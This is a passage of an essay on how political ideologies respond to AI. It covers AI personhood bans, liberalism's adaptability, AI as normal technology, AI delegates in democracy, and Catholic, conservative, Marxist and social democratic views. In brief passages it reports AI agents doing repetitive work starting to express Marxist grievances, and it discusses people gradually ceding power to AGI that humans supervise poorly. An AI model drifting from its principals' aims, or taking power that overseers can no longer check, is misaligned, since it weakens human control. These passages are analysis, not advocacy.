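The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), she argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human, and that personhood for anything its owner can quickly copy would just give more power to capital. The power line example supports her on votes. But the harm that copying would do to elections is a reason to withhold the vote and does not show that the copies are owed nothing.

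American legislators have mostly tried to settle the question of AI personhood by definition. Alexander and Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts 12 states where lawmakers have introduced bills against it since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them. The Idaho law was mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, but newer bills are about AI. A Wisconsin bill would have stopped AI systems from marrying. The sponsor of an Ohio bill argues that only humans are made in God's image. That bill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), would also declare AI systems incapable of consciousness. Pope Leo XIV similarly denies that AI has a moral conscience.

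The bills have support from both parties. Tennessee's bill passed the House 93 to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that its Republican sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for office in Wyoming and abroad. In Kentucky, a Democrat announced a bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Many of the bills share nearly identical wording, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, so the agreement is less spontaneous than it looks.

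Alexander and Caviola think the laws will have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights anyway. The laws mainly stop judges from granting any. Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower bans, such as one on AI voting, because other kinds of legal status might be useful. A company, for example, can own property and pay fines without being able to vote. Goldstein and Salib argue in the earlier *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should have similar private-law rights. They believe a system with something to lose would have a reason to obey the law. Hoel and Aguirre fear that even these limited rights would gradually cause humans to lose power, starting with companies run entirely by machines.

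Narrow bans look like the better choice for now. A ban on AI voting deals with the clearest danger, and a legislature can repeal it if the facts change. A law that declares AI unconscious adds nothing to this protection, and legislators have no special knowledge of whether AI is conscious.

### If no AI system ever becomes a person

Without artificial citizens, most of the argument from voting no longer applies, and neither does the argument from the veil of ignorance, because nobody would have to count copies or imagine what they want. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's case for a new political philosophy therefore depends on somebody choosing to build machines that do not yet exist.

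The argument from the circumstances of justice still partly holds, because AI could make some people far more powerful than others. If the owners of AI no longer needed or feared anyone else, Rawls's two main conditions would fail even in a society whose only members were human.

How much this matters depends on why people should be just. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the British philosopher Brian Barry found two answers in both Hume and Rawls. The first is that justice is a bargain that benefits everyone who takes part. Owners who need nobody would have no reason to keep such a bargain, so theories of this kind would fail when ordinary people most needed them. The second is that people, however powerful, should follow rules that everyone could reasonably accept. The owners would then still owe others a fair share, although they might refuse to give it. Liberals who hold the second view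 could therefore keep their principles.

Other changes to political thought do not depend on artificial persons either. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, a self-described mainstream liberal, thinks conscious AI may be centuries away or may never arrive. But in *Brave New World*, Risse (2023) wants every political tradition to pay much more attention to technology. He proposes new rights to protect people's access to knowledge from threats such as deepfakes, and collective control over the patterns that companies find in everyone's data. Liberals could adopt both proposals without deciding whether a machine can be a citizen.

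## The argument that liberal institutions can adapt

Risse would add some new rights to liberalism. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib make the much bigger claim that democratically governed markets will remain the best institutions even if AI does most of the world's work and people settle other planets. They call this view *long-term liberalism*.

They ask which institutions are most likely to lead to a good future, without trying to describe that future, and go through the standard arguments for markets and democracy one at a time. Each argument depends on some condition, so they check whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would remove it.

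| Standard argument | What it depends on | Goldstein and Salib's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markets draw out scattered knowledge | People know things they cannot put into words | Still holds |
| Markets allocate goods efficiently | Competition, cheap bargaining, few side effects | Mostly stronger |
| Markets reward innovation | Something is left to invent | Holds unless ideas run out |
| Voters pool their knowledge | Many people each know a little | Weaker |
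| Voters correct mistakes | People notice when things go badly | Stronger |
| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | No group can simply impose its values | Stronger |
| Elected leaders provide public goods | Leaders need many supporters | Still holds |
| The vote makes promises to the poor believable | Revolt remains possible | Hard to say |

The last two arguments depend on how far leaders still need and fear the public, and AI could change both.

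### Could AI replace the market?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it requires is scattered among millions of people. Goldstein and Salib argue that computers can help a planner to *aggregate* this information but are much less useful for *eliciting* it, because people cannot put much of what they know into words. A commuter might sincerely say that she would pay £5 extra for a quiet carriage, then buy the cheap ticket every morning. Hayek took a stronger view in 1968, on which there is no fact about what she would pay until she faces the price.

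An AI system that had watched the commuter for years might predict her choices better than she could. But it would have learned from purchases she made with her own money, so even a very good planner would probably have to keep some real markets running.

Their argument about allocation rests on two theorems of welfare economics. Under the first, perfectly competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under the second, a government can steer markets to any such outcome by redistributing wealth at the start. So even a superintelligent planner could not improve on a perfect market for everyone at once. But an economy in which one person owns everything can also be efficient in this sense. Whether ordinary people do well therefore depends on the redistribution, which is a political decision.

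Real markets also fail in ways the theorems do not cover. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to help with some of these failures. Ten thousand neighbours cannot easily bargain with a factory over its smoke today, but their AI agents might do it in seconds. Such agents might also make it easier for companies to fix prices. Goldstein and Salib think side effects that harm everyone everywhere are very rare. That may be true across a galaxy, but carbon dioxide emissions are already an exception on Earth.

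Goldstein and Salib are least convincing on monopoly. MacAskill fears that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them forever. They reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates world markets now. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and others can also find better ways to use it. Standard Oil had already lost a good deal of its market share before the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

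But Rockefeller's oil could not design a better refinery, whereas an AI company that used its best system to build the next one might own both the resource and the improvements to it. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement (Clark 2026). Several companies have so far stayed close to one another, as Goldstein and Salib would expect, but people were still running the research.

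The most radical objection is that markets will be pointless once everyone can have whatever they want. Goldstein and Salib doubt this will happen. People who have nearly everything may still prefer a little more of one thing to a little more of another, and a growing population could leave less for each person. Some things, such as flats overlooking Central Park, will also stay scarce however rich people become.

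MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse raise a related worry about trade. If two civilisations each want as much of the universe as possible, and don't care when they get it, any exchange of territory that helps one must hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib answer that both could still gain by specialising. One might research propulsion while the other learned to turn matter into computers, so that both could use more of the universe before its expansion carried distant galaxies out of reach.

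### Could AI make voting less useful?

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why large groups can make good decisions. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument for democracy will weaken, because new technology should make individual predictions very accurate, so voting will improve on them less.

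AI advice could even make the majority less reliable. If all 101 voters follow the same AI adviser, which is right 95 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 95 per cent of the time. Each voter is much better informed than before, but the group does slightly worse because everyone makes the same mistakes.

Goldstein and Salib rely more on error correction. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best. This ability should matter more when nobody knows which policies will work and a dictator might live for centuries. But error correction requires mistakes to be reversible. Voters can repeal a bad tax five years later, but they cannot vote out a president who has gained sole command of an automated army. Losing candidates also accept defeat partly because they expect another chance, and they would have less reason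 to accept it if the winner could use AI to stay in office permanently.

Goldstein and Salib argue from pluralism that democracy helps people with different values live together. They expect it to become more important if enhanced humans and many kinds of AI join the disagreement. They also hope that debate will improve people's morals. People who isolate themselves to protect their beliefs may die without passing them on, while those who try to spread their beliefs have to talk to people who might change their minds. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this works only if open debate favours true ideas over catchy ones. Social media gives some reason to doubt that it does.

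Other writers worry about *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes permanent. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could use AI to preserve its goals indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent one. They see no reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create it. This answers the fear that people will vote for lock-in reasonably well, but it doesn't address the possibility that a group could seize power without their agreement.

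They add that locked-in values might do little harm, since markets can satisfy selfish people's preferences without anyone becoming more moral. They admit that this assumes welfare consists of satisfying preferences. If a good life requires particular things, such as friendship or art, an efficient economy could keep supplying the wrong things forever.

### Were the first industrial nations liberal?

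Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Marx, who noticed real dangers in industrialisation but did not foresee how liberal institutions would respond to them. They point out that nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined the coal miner's job giving way to the ultrasound technician's. Their premise is that early industrial nations were liberal, for which they cite two works of economic history in a footnote.

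Whether the premise is true depends on what "liberal" means. Britain in 1780 had secure property, free contracts and a parliament. If "liberal" also means democratic, Britain did not qualify. Fewer than one adult in ten could vote even after the Reform Act of 1832, and women did not get the vote on equal terms until 1928. Germany industrialised under a powerful monarchy. The United States was more democratic for white men, but until 1865 it protected property in enslaved people.

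The order of events supports their argument about markets better than their argument about democracy. British wages began to keep pace with output around 1840, nearly three decades before ordinary male householders in the towns could vote, so democracy can't have ended the pause in wage growth. If Allen is right, the reinvestment of profits ended it. Democracy came later, after riots and mass petitions, and British voters then helped to bring about pensions and national insurance. Britain did eventually avoid the crisis that Marx predicted through its liberal institutions, but only after people excluded from those institutions had rebuilt them. Liberal institutions collapsed in Italy and Germany, so a history of liberalism's successes partly reflects which countries' institutions survived.

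AI is arriving under better conditions than the first factories did in one respect, because most rich countries already have universal suffrage and a welfare state, and the country where those factories opened had neither. But *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites figures showing that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion in 2024. India accounts for most of that drop, because the researchers behind the figures no longer classify it as a democracy. Even so, by their count 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar describes liberal institutions as already caught in crises that reinforce one another, although he thinks AI might also offer the best way out.

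### AI as normal technology

Liberal institutions would have a much easier task if AI changed society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that those effects will be minor.

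They reach this conclusion by separating three processes that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In *adoption*, people and companies decide to use the products and then change how they work. Each process has its own limits on how fast it can go, so a sudden advance in invention need not change society suddenly.

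Radiology is a good example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

The evidence from late 2026 fits the thesis better on adoption than on invention. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, yet only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16 per cent of American employees used AI daily at work in the third quarter of 2026. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a roundtable of historians in November that the way people are taking up generative AI is normal and even boring.

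This is still fast by historical standards. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, and about half by 1920. The two measures are not quite comparable, because a company that uses a chatbot once a fortnight may count as a user of AI.

Slow adoption across the economy also offers limited reassurance about politics. AI companies can adopt their own systems at once, so AI research could speed up while hospitals and law firms changed slowly. A government that wanted to automate repression would need only its own police and army to adopt the technology. The Substack writer oliviahelens argues more generally, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, they won't necessarily resemble those of earlier technologies.

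Narayanan and Kapoor now put more weight on how much institutions must change. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI would not require "drastic policy interventions". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, but say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". These positions are compatible, since the 2025 essay mainly rejected emergency measures against superintelligence. But the 2026 paper shows that someone can believe AI is normal technology and still think today's institutions are not good enough.

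### Perez on the computing revolution

The economist Carlota Perez thinks AI is part of the technological revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. Writing for Project Syndicate in March 2024, she distinguished a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution, which is a cluster of connected inventions, usually with a cheap new input and new infrastructure. She counts five such revolutions since the 1770s, including the current one. AI depends on the internet and powerful chips, so she compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries midway through the age of mass production without starting a new age.

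Dependence on older inventions seems a poor test of a technological revolution, because the car depended on steel and Perez still puts it at the centre of its own revolution. Her definition is more useful, but AI fits it better now than in 2024. Cheap machine reasoning looks like a new input to most kinds of office work, and companies are building huge data centres to supply it. Even if she is right about the label, it is a poor guide to how much AI will change, since she does not count electrification as a revolution either, and it changed nearly everyone's life.

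Perez argues that the early decades of each revolution are turbulent because governments stand back while investors experiment. Populists and monopolies thrive, and governments later introduce institutions that spread the gains. After Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913, those institutions were the welfare state of the post-war boom. She calls support for fascism and communism extreme cases of the same resentment that feeds populism. This claim goes too far, since communists took power in Russia in 1917, when the country had hardly any cars. But if computing is the current revolution, its equivalent of the welfare state is overdue, and Perez thinks politics is delaying it. She would start by subsidising greener investment and regulating industries and platforms, though her main aim is to tie finance back to the real economy. Governments could do all of this without a new political philosophy.

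### Using AI to improve democracy

Some researchers want to use AI to help institutions adapt faster. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes doing this at three levels. The first would inform voters and officials. The second would give each citizen an AI delegate to watch council meetings, claim benefits and suggest how to vote. The third would set rules to limit the companies that own the technology.

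The same researcher's experiments show that AI delegates are still far from reliable. In Japan, AI models told left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models had access to the party's website but very few newspapers. AI agents that advised on shareholder votes mostly made the same recommendations as professional advisers, but small changes in wording could reverse them. Agents that did a lot of repetitive work were more likely to start expressing Marxist grievances, which would be a problem in a conservative voter's delegate. When a group of agents tried to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they got almost nothing done.

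Free Systems treats these as design problems, and most of them probably are. Ownership is a harder problem because a citizen might ask her delegate to file a complaint against the company that runs it, and that company could change the delegate's behaviour at any time. AI companies have published constitutions for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own. One suggestion is for a company to accept outside reviewers with the power to stop its work if its competitors do the same, as countries do in arms control.

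Other adaptations are less ambitious and already under way. Harvard's Ash Center reports that California has passed a law intended to make permanent its public deliberation programme, the first run by an American state. For AI used inside government, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, 2025) recommends technical safeguards, adaptable regulation and arrangements that keep people meaningfully in charge.

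### Should democracies allow AGI at all?

All of these proposals assume that companies will keep building more capable AI. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask whether democracies should let companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. They argue that such a technology would change everyone's life, so a few companies have no right to decide alone to build it. Companies that ask the public for suggestions still decide which questions to ask. If voters chose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a publicly funded programme alongside the private ones.

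A liberal might object that inventors have never needed voters' permission. The steam engine spread without a referendum, and a society that had required one might have stayed poor. But Lazar and Pascal point out that countries have restricted human cloning, and AGI might affect self-government more directly than either cloning or the steam engine.

Lazar and Pascal fear that people would hand over power voluntarily. If AGI governed better than humans, voters would have good reasons to let it enforce the rules in one agency, then write them, and eventually choose society's priorities. No single step would look like the end of democracy. They doubt that human oversight would prevent this, since decades of research on automation have found that people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works. This is a serious problem for Goldstein and Salib, who rely on voters to correct mistakes,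 because voters might lose the habit and skill of overruling an AI system long before they lost the legal power to do so.

Deciding on AGI democratically would not require a new philosophy. The idea that people should have a say in decisions that transform their lives is at least as old as Rousseau. The difficulty is practical, because one country's voters cannot stop companies in another.

### When updated liberalism becomes something new

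Goldstein and Salib write that liberal institutions will have to change, "perhaps radically." This makes their slogan hard to disprove, because if every successful reform counts as an update to liberalism, then liberalism will last by definition.

A better test of novelty is whether supporters can still justify the institutions by appealing to individual liberty and development, which Freeden places at the core of liberalism. This matters more than how different the institutions look. The welfare reforms that Hobhouse defended in 1911 passed this test.

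| Update | Reason its supporters could give | Step on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI tools that explain ballot questions | People can choose better for themselves | New policy inside a tradition |
| A public vote before companies build AGI | People should share in decisions that transform their lives | New policy inside a tradition |
| Binding constitutions for AI companies | Private rulers need limits as much as kings did | Tradition rebuilt around the same core |
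| Rights and special voting rules for AI citizens | New kinds of person deserve freedom too | Tradition rebuilt around the same core |
| AI that sets society's priorities without human approval | People will be better off, although they no longer decide | Full ideology with a new core |

The last row would be a new philosophy even if elections continued and shops stayed open. People might be healthy, rich and content, but they would no longer govern themselves, which a liberal in the tradition of Mill or Green would consider a great loss.

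Goldstein and Salib would oppose rule by AI today, because nobody can count on an AI ruler being perfect. But they define liberalism by its institutions, which they defend because they expect them to produce the most welfare. If an AI government reliably produced more welfare, their argument would support giving up democracy. A liberal who values self-government for its own sake would still have a reason to keep it.

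## How conservatism, Catholic social teaching, socialism and republicanism respond to AI

Conservatives, Catholics, socialists and republicans have begun to apply their old principles to AI, as liberals have. ("Republicans" here are people who think freedom means having no master, whatever their party.) Most have kept their core concepts so far. But the conservative belief in rewarding effort, the Catholic belief in the dignity of work and the socialist belief in the claims of labour all took shape in societies where nearly everyone had to work.

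### Catholic social teaching

Leo XIV deliberately compares AI to industrialisation. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum*, and that the Church now faced another. He signed his own letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It came about three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas *Rerum Novarum* came 120 years after Arkwright built his first mill, so an old tradition can respond to new technology much faster than it once did, at least in writing.

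The core concept in Catholic social teaching is human dignity, which it holds that everyone has, however weak or unproductive they are. In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no experiences, body or moral conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. On this view, a system might answer a moral question correctly, but it could not feel bound by the answer or regret ignoring it.

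Leo XIV (2026) said in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers on 30 October, that giving AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people harmed by them facing "a faceless entity". Suppose a hospital's AI system prescribes the wrong drug and the law holds only the system responsible. The patient could win in court and collect nothing, because the system has no money. This is a good objection to letting companies shift liability onto their products. It is weaker against legal personality in general, since a legislature could require AI systems to carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers.

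Leo XIV also said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. He urged the governments due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But he suggested that the most urgent problem was a lack of institutions. He said people already know many of the right principles and now need bodies, especially international ones, that can set shared standards, examine decisions and compensate those harmed. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, co-sponsored the meeting. Leo XIV's position is therefore that AI mostly doesn't require new principles, but does require new institutions.

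Leo XIII's case for a living wage is harder to apply to AI. He argued that an agreed wage can be unjust because the poor must work to stay alive. If a government paid everyone enough to live on, nobody would have to take a job, and by his reasoning any wage that people freely accepted would be fair. Without such a payment, if machines were cheaper than people, a living wage would protect only those who still had jobs, and it might lead employers to replace them too.

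Later popes gave work a second justification. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II argued that what work does for the worker matters more than what it produces, because people develop through working. Catholics can therefore regret mass unemployment even when everyone has a decent income. But unpaid work, such as raising children or nursing a dying parent, also counts as work in John Paul II's sense, so Catholics could keep the dignity of work while loosening its link with wages. They would then need another basis for sharing wealth, and Leo XIV offers one by treating access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge, as a matter of justice.

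### Conservatives and the pace of change

According to Freeden, a core conservative belief is that change should be gradual and grow out of what already exists. Gregory Conti, who teaches political philosophy, applies this to AI in the American magazine Compact. He argues that a house keeps its identity if its owners add a wing one decade and replace the roof the next, but not if it burns down overnight and somebody puts up a different building. He quotes Burke's fear that the French Revolution would break the links between generations and leave people "little better than the flies of summer". AI could break those links too, because parents who cannot guess which skills will matter in ten years have little advice to give their children.

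Conti thinks AI differs in kind from the steam engine because people are no longer the only users of language. He therefore objects to today's chatbots as well as future superintelligence. He wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit the spread of AI that imitates people and competes with human writers and artists. He points out that countries already give up other things that might make them richer, such as child labour.

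Many American conservatives support AI companies because they support free markets. Conti argues that AI could end the market economy these conservatives want to protect, and that "America's loudest anti-communists might wind up proving Marx right." His reason is that most people in a market economy live on wages, so capitalism as people know it would be over if machines did all the work and the state paid everyone an income. He adds that Hume and Locke both justified private property by scarcity, so abundance would remove the justification.

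Conti would prefer a property-owning democracy, in which many people own wealth and careful savers do well. But people without wages have nothing to save, and someone who lives on dividends from a robot factory works no harder than someone who lives on a basic income. His alternative makes sense only if human work stays valuable, so it depends on stopping the technology first.

Stopping AI development would also be awkward for a conservative. Conti argues that people who distrust regulators cannot consistently let AI develop and trust officials to control it later. Yet officials would also have to enforce his limits, by deciding which software imitates people too closely and perhaps by checking what people run on their own computers. His argument about pace is stronger, but it depends on AI changing daily life quickly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, the change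 will be gradual, as conservatives prefer.

Other conservatives have avoided proposing policies. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank best known for defending free markets, announced a Council on AI Ethics. According to the institute's *AI Ethics Council*, the council has 19 members, is led by M. Anthony Mills, and takes its inspiration from President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, which Leon Kass first chaired. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document, Boyd puts the question of who people are and hope to become before that of what to do about AI. He takes no position on how society as a whole should respond, but he opposes the wish of some in Silicon Valley to merge humans with machines.

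The council's method comes from Kass, who argued against human cloning by appealing to "the wisdom of repugnance". He thought a strong gut reaction often reflects a reason people cannot yet put into words. One of Boyd's examples is a churchgoer who finds a sermon oddly flat and then learns AI wrote it. Most people would feel cheated, and that feeling seems to reflect something real about what a sermon is for. But repugnance alone has a poor record. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Boyd concedes that gut feelings may provoke people more than they prove anything, so conservatives still need arguments like Conti's to show which feelings deserve trust.

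### Two traditions in one person

American conservatives have worked with free-market liberals since the 1950s in an alliance known as *fusionism*. It held together partly because both groups opposed communism and a large state, but AI is now dividing them.

Dean Ball wrote the Trump administration's plan for AI and has since left the government. In a passage quoted in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, he calls the state a "tragic necessity" and thinks AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. He finds this intriguing as a classical liberal but frightening as a conservative, because he distrusts top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones. He opposes almost all regulation of AI but has called for guardrails against catastrophic risks.

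Compact raises a deeper problem for classical liberals. They want governments to leave business alone because they fear an all-powerful state, yet some people in the industry expect the winner of the AI race to control the world. If those people are right, leaving business alone could produce the kind of government classical liberals most fear. Ball replied that he does not think a single world power is likely. He compared AI to the industrial revolution, in which much of the change "was done to people rather than by them". He thinks the industrial revolution ended well, but that it would not have been crazy to oppose it at the time.

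Ball describes a conflict between classical liberalism and conservatism, but both traditions can still offer answers, one based on what liberty requires and the other on what continuity requires. The conflict matters more for American politics than for political philosophy, since many Republicans have relied on not having to choose between them.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that right-wing ideas are the best preparation for AI. One of these ideas is protectionism. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one usually gets richer but may lose control of its own affairs, as many countries did when trade prepared the way for colonial rule. Ngo suggests that the whole human economy could soon be in the small country's position, facing companies and products that AI systems control. He accepts that barriers would slow growth but doesn't see this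 as a problem, because he expects society to be struggling with the pace of change already. Countries without barriers might then overtake the rest, but he hopes that the United States and China could deter them together if they trusted each other. That trust would be hard to build through a policy that starts from suspicion of foreigners.

Ngo also thinks egalitarians rely on the belief that people have similar abilities, which the existence of much cleverer beings would disprove. Some egalitarians may rely on it, but the case for equal rights has never depended on it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. Rawls likewise requires only that people have the moral powers to a minimum degree to be owed equal rights.

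### Marxists and the Luddites of *n+1*

Writers on the left disagree about whether transformative AI is coming. In autumn 2025 the literary magazine *n+1* told readers in an editorial that it was fine to be a Luddite. Its editors described the output of AI models as statistical recombination of old text, expected progress to stall and urged writers to refuse AI in creative work.

In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2026) calls this denial. He points out that AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and broken into real computer systems. He accepts that there is an investment bubble and that AI labs exaggerate. But he expects AI to match people at every task by 2040, a date he first suggested in 2023, and believes it will start "a new phase of class struggle". He borrows the term *remainder humanism*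 from the scholar Leif Weatherby for the habit of defining as human whatever machines cannot yet do, a definition that has to narrow each time machines improve.

Villarreal is clearly right about the forecast, because progress did not stall. But he has not refuted the case for refusing AI, which does not depend on AI working badly. The Yorkshire cloth finishers of 1812 knew the new machinery worked, and it threatened them because it did. A writer can likewise think AI writes well and still refuse to use it, because she wants writing to remain something people do for one another.

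### What happens to exploitation when nobody works

Marxists who accept that AI may replace labour face a problem in their own theory. Marx thought that only human labour creates new value. Suppose a factory hand works eight hours a day and produces enough in the first four to cover his wage. The owner keeps what the worker makes in the other four, which Marx called *surplus value*, and the worker is exploited because he does not get it. A machine only passes on its cost to the goods it helps to make.

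On this theory, a fully automated factory creates no surplus value. Marx could still explain its profits, because he thought competition moves surplus value from firms with many workers to firms with many machines. But if every factory were automated, there would be no surplus value to move. By Marx's account nobody would be exploited, however rich the owners became, which is an odd result for a theory meant to explain what is wrong with capitalism.

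In notes from the late 1850s, which Conti quotes, Marx predicted that science and machinery would make wealth depend less and less on labour time, until workers merely supervised the machines. "With that," he wrote, "production based on exchange value breaks down." He expected capitalism to end and people to use the freed time for their own development. He doesn't explain in these notes why the owners would share the machines rather than keep them, as the family with the car factory does in Carvalho's example.

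The American economist John Roemer revised Marx's definition of exploitation in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982). Roughly, he counts a group as exploited if its members would be better off leaving with an equal share of society's productive property, and the rest would be worse off. Suppose one person in a country of 100 owns all the machines, which make goods worth $10 million a year, and gives each of the other 99 people $10,000. Nobody works, so nobody is exploited in Marx's sense. The 99 are still exploited by Roemer's definition, because equal shares would give everyone $100,000.

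This preserves the complaint by basing it on ownership instead of labour, which brings Marxists closer to egalitarian liberals. But it does not replace the workers who were supposed to act on the complaint. Marx relied on factory workers because industry needed them and brought them together, so they could organise and stop production. The 99 people in the example have a strong claim but nothing they can withhold to press it. AI could therefore make socialism's goal of abundance for everyone easier to reach while removing the class Marx expected to achieve it.

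China's ruling party faces another version of the problem. Its leaders treat AI as a *productive force*, Marx's term for the technology and skills that drive history, and Xi Jinping has promoted "new quality productive forces" since 2023. But the Chinese constitution says that the working class leads the state, and Xi warned in 2021 against welfare that rewards laziness. Both positions would be hard to maintain if machines did most of the work. The party would probably find public ownership of AI easier to justify than a large basic income.

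### Taxing machines or giving them away

Social democrats have more practical tools than Marxists do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey many of them, from basic income to taxes on robots and computing power. They start with a simple account of production, in which the economy needs physical capital *K* (machines, including computers and robots) and cognitive work *S* to direct it. People and AI both supply *S*:

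*Y* = (*αK*^*θ* + (1 − *α*)*S*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*), with *θ* < 0

*Y* is total output and *α* sets the relative weight of capital. The negative *θ* means more thinking is a poor substitute for more machines, since a plan for a factory, however good, produces nothing until someone builds the factory.

As long as people are needed for some tasks, they keep a share of income. Once AI can do everything, cognitive work becomes plentiful and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. For example, if *α* is ½, *θ* is −1, and each input earns what it adds to output, capital's share of income is *S*/(*K* + *S*), where *K* is physical capital and *S* is cognitive work. The owners of capital then get half of income when the two inputs are equal, and 99 per cent when cognitive work is 99 times as plentiful as capital.

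This matters because people own capital so unequally. Most have few shares, even though everyone has a brain to work with. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

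They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are those that share out the income from capital, either by spreading its ownership or by taxing it to pay for a basic income. Suppose wages fall from 60 per cent of national income to 5 per cent, and the rest goes to capital. A 20 per cent tax on wages would raise 12 per cent of national income before the fall and 1 per cent afterwards. The same tax on income from capital would raise 8 per cent before and 19 per cent afterwards. A basic income funded by wage taxes would therefore fail when people most needed it.

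Spreading ownership, or *universal basic capital*, means giving everyone assets that pay an income. Russia tried something similar between 1992 and 1994, giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up controlling much of the country's industry. A government could avoid this by holding the shares in a public wealth fund and paying everyone a dividend, as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. But politicians can easily redirect that money. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

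Countries without their own AI companies have less to tax. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to inequality within a country whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. Social democrats built the welfare state by taxing wealth inside national borders. In most countries, they would now need the state to buy foreign shares, tax what AI companies sell there or reach an international agreement.

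Social democrats could adopt any of these tools without giving up equality or community, but they would have to change their ideas about contribution. They have usually defended benefits as something that workers pay for and earn, as with Bismarck's insurance and many state pensions, whereas a dividend for everyone rests on citizenship alone.

### Republicanism and the kind master

Republicans have an older idea of freedom, which Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived in the late twentieth century. Most liberals count someone as free if nobody interferes with them. Republicans think a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time. Pettit says one person *dominates* another to the extent that they can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and with impunity. Republicans therefore consider people free when they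 have enough power of their own to hold others to account.

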